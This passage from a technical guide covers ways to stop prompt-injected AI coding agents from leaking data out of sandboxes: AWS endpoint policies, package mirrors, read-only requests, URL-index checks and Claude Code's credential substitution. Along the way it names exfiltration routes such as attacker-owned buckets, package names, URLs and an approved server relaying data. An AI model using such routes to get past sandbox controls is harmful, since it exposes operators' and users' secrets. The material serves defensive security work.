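The header also can't prevent misuse of an approved account. If an agent has the company's login for a code host, it may be able to create a public repository under the company's account, which is on the list. The operator has to prevent this through the account's permissions, for instance by giving the agent a credential that can read code but not publish it.

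### Endpoint policies limited to one organisation

AWS customers can restrict access by account without a decrypting proxy by attaching a policy to a private endpoint. AWS applies the policy to each request that arrives through that endpoint. It can check the account and bucket directly because it already receives the request and knows who owns each of them.

AWS recommends checking two things. The credentials must belong to the company's organisation, a group of AWS accounts under common management, and so must the resource that the request concerns. The two conditions stop different misuse:

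- If hijacked code uses an attacker's key, the condition on credentials refuses the request.
- If hijacked code uses the company's own key to write to an attacker's bucket, the credentials are acceptable, and only the condition on resources refuses the request. The attacker can arrange for the bucket to accept the company's key, because the bucket's owner decides who may write to it.

The condition on resources would also stop the attacker's key from writing to the attacker's bucket. The condition on credentials still adds protection if the resource condition has too broad an exception.

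Such rules usually need exceptions. Some AWS services keep files, such as pre-trained models for its machine-learning service, in buckets that AWS owns, and a strict policy would block access to them. Business partners may need to exchange files through their own buckets. The policy also blocks downloads of datasets and software from public buckets in other accounts. AWS counts this as a benefit because such files can contain malicious code, but it may surprise a team whose agent depends on them.

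An endpoint policy affects only traffic through the endpoint. If the sandbox also has ordinary internet access, hijacked code can reach the same service at its public address, so the operator has to block that route. AWS's *Perimeter overview* says customers should check which services support endpoints and endpoint policies. The operator needs a different control for services that don't support both.

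AWS offers a companion rule that applies to the company's own credentials wherever someone uses them. It would stop those credentials from writing to an outside bucket even if the traffic avoided the endpoint, but it has no effect on an attacker's key because the attacker's account is outside the company's organisation.

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* calls all of these controls coarse-grained and says they don't replace detailed permissions. A large company may have hundreds of accounts in one organisation, including some with public buckets. An agent usually needs only one or two buckets, so its operator can name them in the policy instead of allowing the whole organisation.

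### Internal package mirrors

A company can also keep the agent away from a shared service by running its own copy, which for a package registry is called a mirror. The company puts the packages the agent needs on an internal server and replaces the public registry with that server on the allowlist.

Giving the agent a package mirror instead of the public registry stops a hijacked agent from publishing private data as a public package, provided the mirror refuses uploads from the sandbox or at least keeps them where outsiders can't read them. The mirror can also have an address that no other customer uses, so even a simple address rule would limit the agent to it.

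Someone has to keep a mirror updated with new packages and security fixes, and an agent that needs a missing package has to wait. Many mirrors reduce this work by fetching a missing package from the public registry when a user first asks for it. Such a mirror still sends the requested name to an outside server, so an agent can send out small amounts of information in the names it requests. Limiting the mirror to a fixed set of packages prevents this but is less convenient.

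A mirror doesn't make packages safe either. If it copies a malicious package, the agent can install it as easily as from the public registry. But a mirror lets the company review packages before the agent installs them, and code from a malicious package will have fewer places to send any data it finds.

The effort is easier to justify for a sandbox with a narrow purpose. OpenAI's preset list for Codex includes registries for many programming languages, but a typical project uses only one or two. Mirroring those might let the operator remove the whole preset.

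### Read-only requests

An operator can stop ordinary uploads to any account by restricting the agent to read-only requests, without knowing which accounts exist or how each service identifies them. Each HTTP request has a method, such as GET to retrieve a page or POST to submit data, and Codex's cloud service can block every method except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

A filter has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to enforce a rule against POST requests, because the method is inside the encrypted request. The rule also breaks some harmless tools. Git, the standard program for managing versions of code, uses POST to download a repository over HTTPS, and AI model providers generally use POST for every question. An operator may need exceptions for the code host and the model provider, which are the kinds of host where uploads pose a risk.

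A read-only request can still leak data in its web address, as with the stolen token in GitHub's example. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. The user may not notice the request, because it can happen in the background when an agent loads an image or previews a link.

When ChatGPT or one of its agents retrieves a web page, OpenAI checks the exact address, instead of only the domain, against an index of public web addresses. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds the index, so an address in it is unlikely to include a particular user's secret, and the agent can load the page automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to look for another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to load the page.

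This check limits what a request can contain, which none of the rules about destinations do. It suits public articles and images but would be impractical for much of a coding agent's work, because a private code repository or a newly created download link won't be in a public index. OpenAI acknowledges that the check also doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, so an approved page can still contain an injection.

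OpenAI gives redirects as another reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites, because a link to a trusted domain can forward the visitor elsewhere. A proxy that checks every connection is less vulnerable to this than a tool that checks only the original link, because the client normally has to make a new request to the second site, and the proxy can refuse it.

### Credential substitution in Claude Code

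The controls above try to restrict where data can go. Anthropic has also added a way to keep particular secrets out of the sandbox, so that hijacked code has nothing useful to steal. The user or administrator first lists the environment variables (named values that programs can read) or files that contain secrets. Claude Code then handles each secret as follows:

1. A command in the sandbox looks for the secret and finds a placeholder, which Claude Code has created for that session.
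2. The command puts the placeholder in a request, as it would the real secret, and sends the request to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the destination against the allowlist and decrypts the request.
4. If the destination is also one of the hosts named for that secret, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value and forwards the request. Any other approved host receives only the placeholder.

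If the operator names no hosts for a secret, the proxy supplies the real secret to every host on the allowlist. This is too broad when the allowlist includes sites where outsiders can read uploads, so each secret should have its own short list of hosts.

Substitution works only if the proxy terminates TLS, which Claude Code's proxy doesn't do by default. Without TLS termination, the service receives the placeholder unchanged and the login fails, but the secret doesn't leak. Claude Code also ignores substitution settings in a project's own files. Otherwise, a malicious project could configure the proxy to send the user's secrets to a host chosen by the attacker.

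Masking only part of a file can fail less safely. Claude Code looks for the secret using a pattern that the operator supplies. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the real file readable by default. Anthropic recommends a stricter setting when the file might contain a secret that the pattern could miss. On macOS, Claude Code normally blocks the whole file instead, so tools that use the file to log in stop working inside the sandbox.

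For some services, replacing the placeholder with the real secret isn't enough. An AWS client uses its secret to calculate a signature from the contents of each request, so signing with a placeholder produces the wrong signature. The proxy therefore calculates a new one with the real values. It can't do this for certain requests, including streaming uploads and links that the client signed in advance, so by default it rejects those signed with a placeholder.

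An attacker can't steal the secret and use it later from another computer, because a stolen placeholder doesn't work outside the session. The operator also doesn't have to search logs and command output for the real key after an incident, because the commands never had it.

However, hijacked code can still use the secret through the proxy while the session lasts. If a code host's token permits publishing, the hijacked code can publish, because the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. The token should therefore have as few permissions as possible, even though the agent never receives it.

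Substitution also protects only the secrets on the operator's list. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, and by default, commands in the sandbox can read most files on the computer. Source code and customer records are harder to protect. An agent can't fix a program if it sees only a placeholder for the code, so the real data has to be in the sandbox, and hijacked code can send that data to any approved host that will accept it.

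Another gap is that a request may carry an attacker's own key. Claude Code's proxy replaces the placeholders it created, but Anthropic doesn't describe it removing other credentials from requests. A stricter proxy could discard every credential the client sends to a given host and always insert the company's own. That would tie the traffic to the company's account even at a service with no tenant restrictions. But the proxy would need to know every place the service accepts a credential, which may include the URL or request body.

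Even a proxy that identified the account correctly could not control the connections that the service itself makes. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reports research in which an approved server passed data to a server that the sandbox had never contacted. If leaking certain data would be intolerable, the operator should keep it out of any sandbox with outside network access, however short the allowlist.
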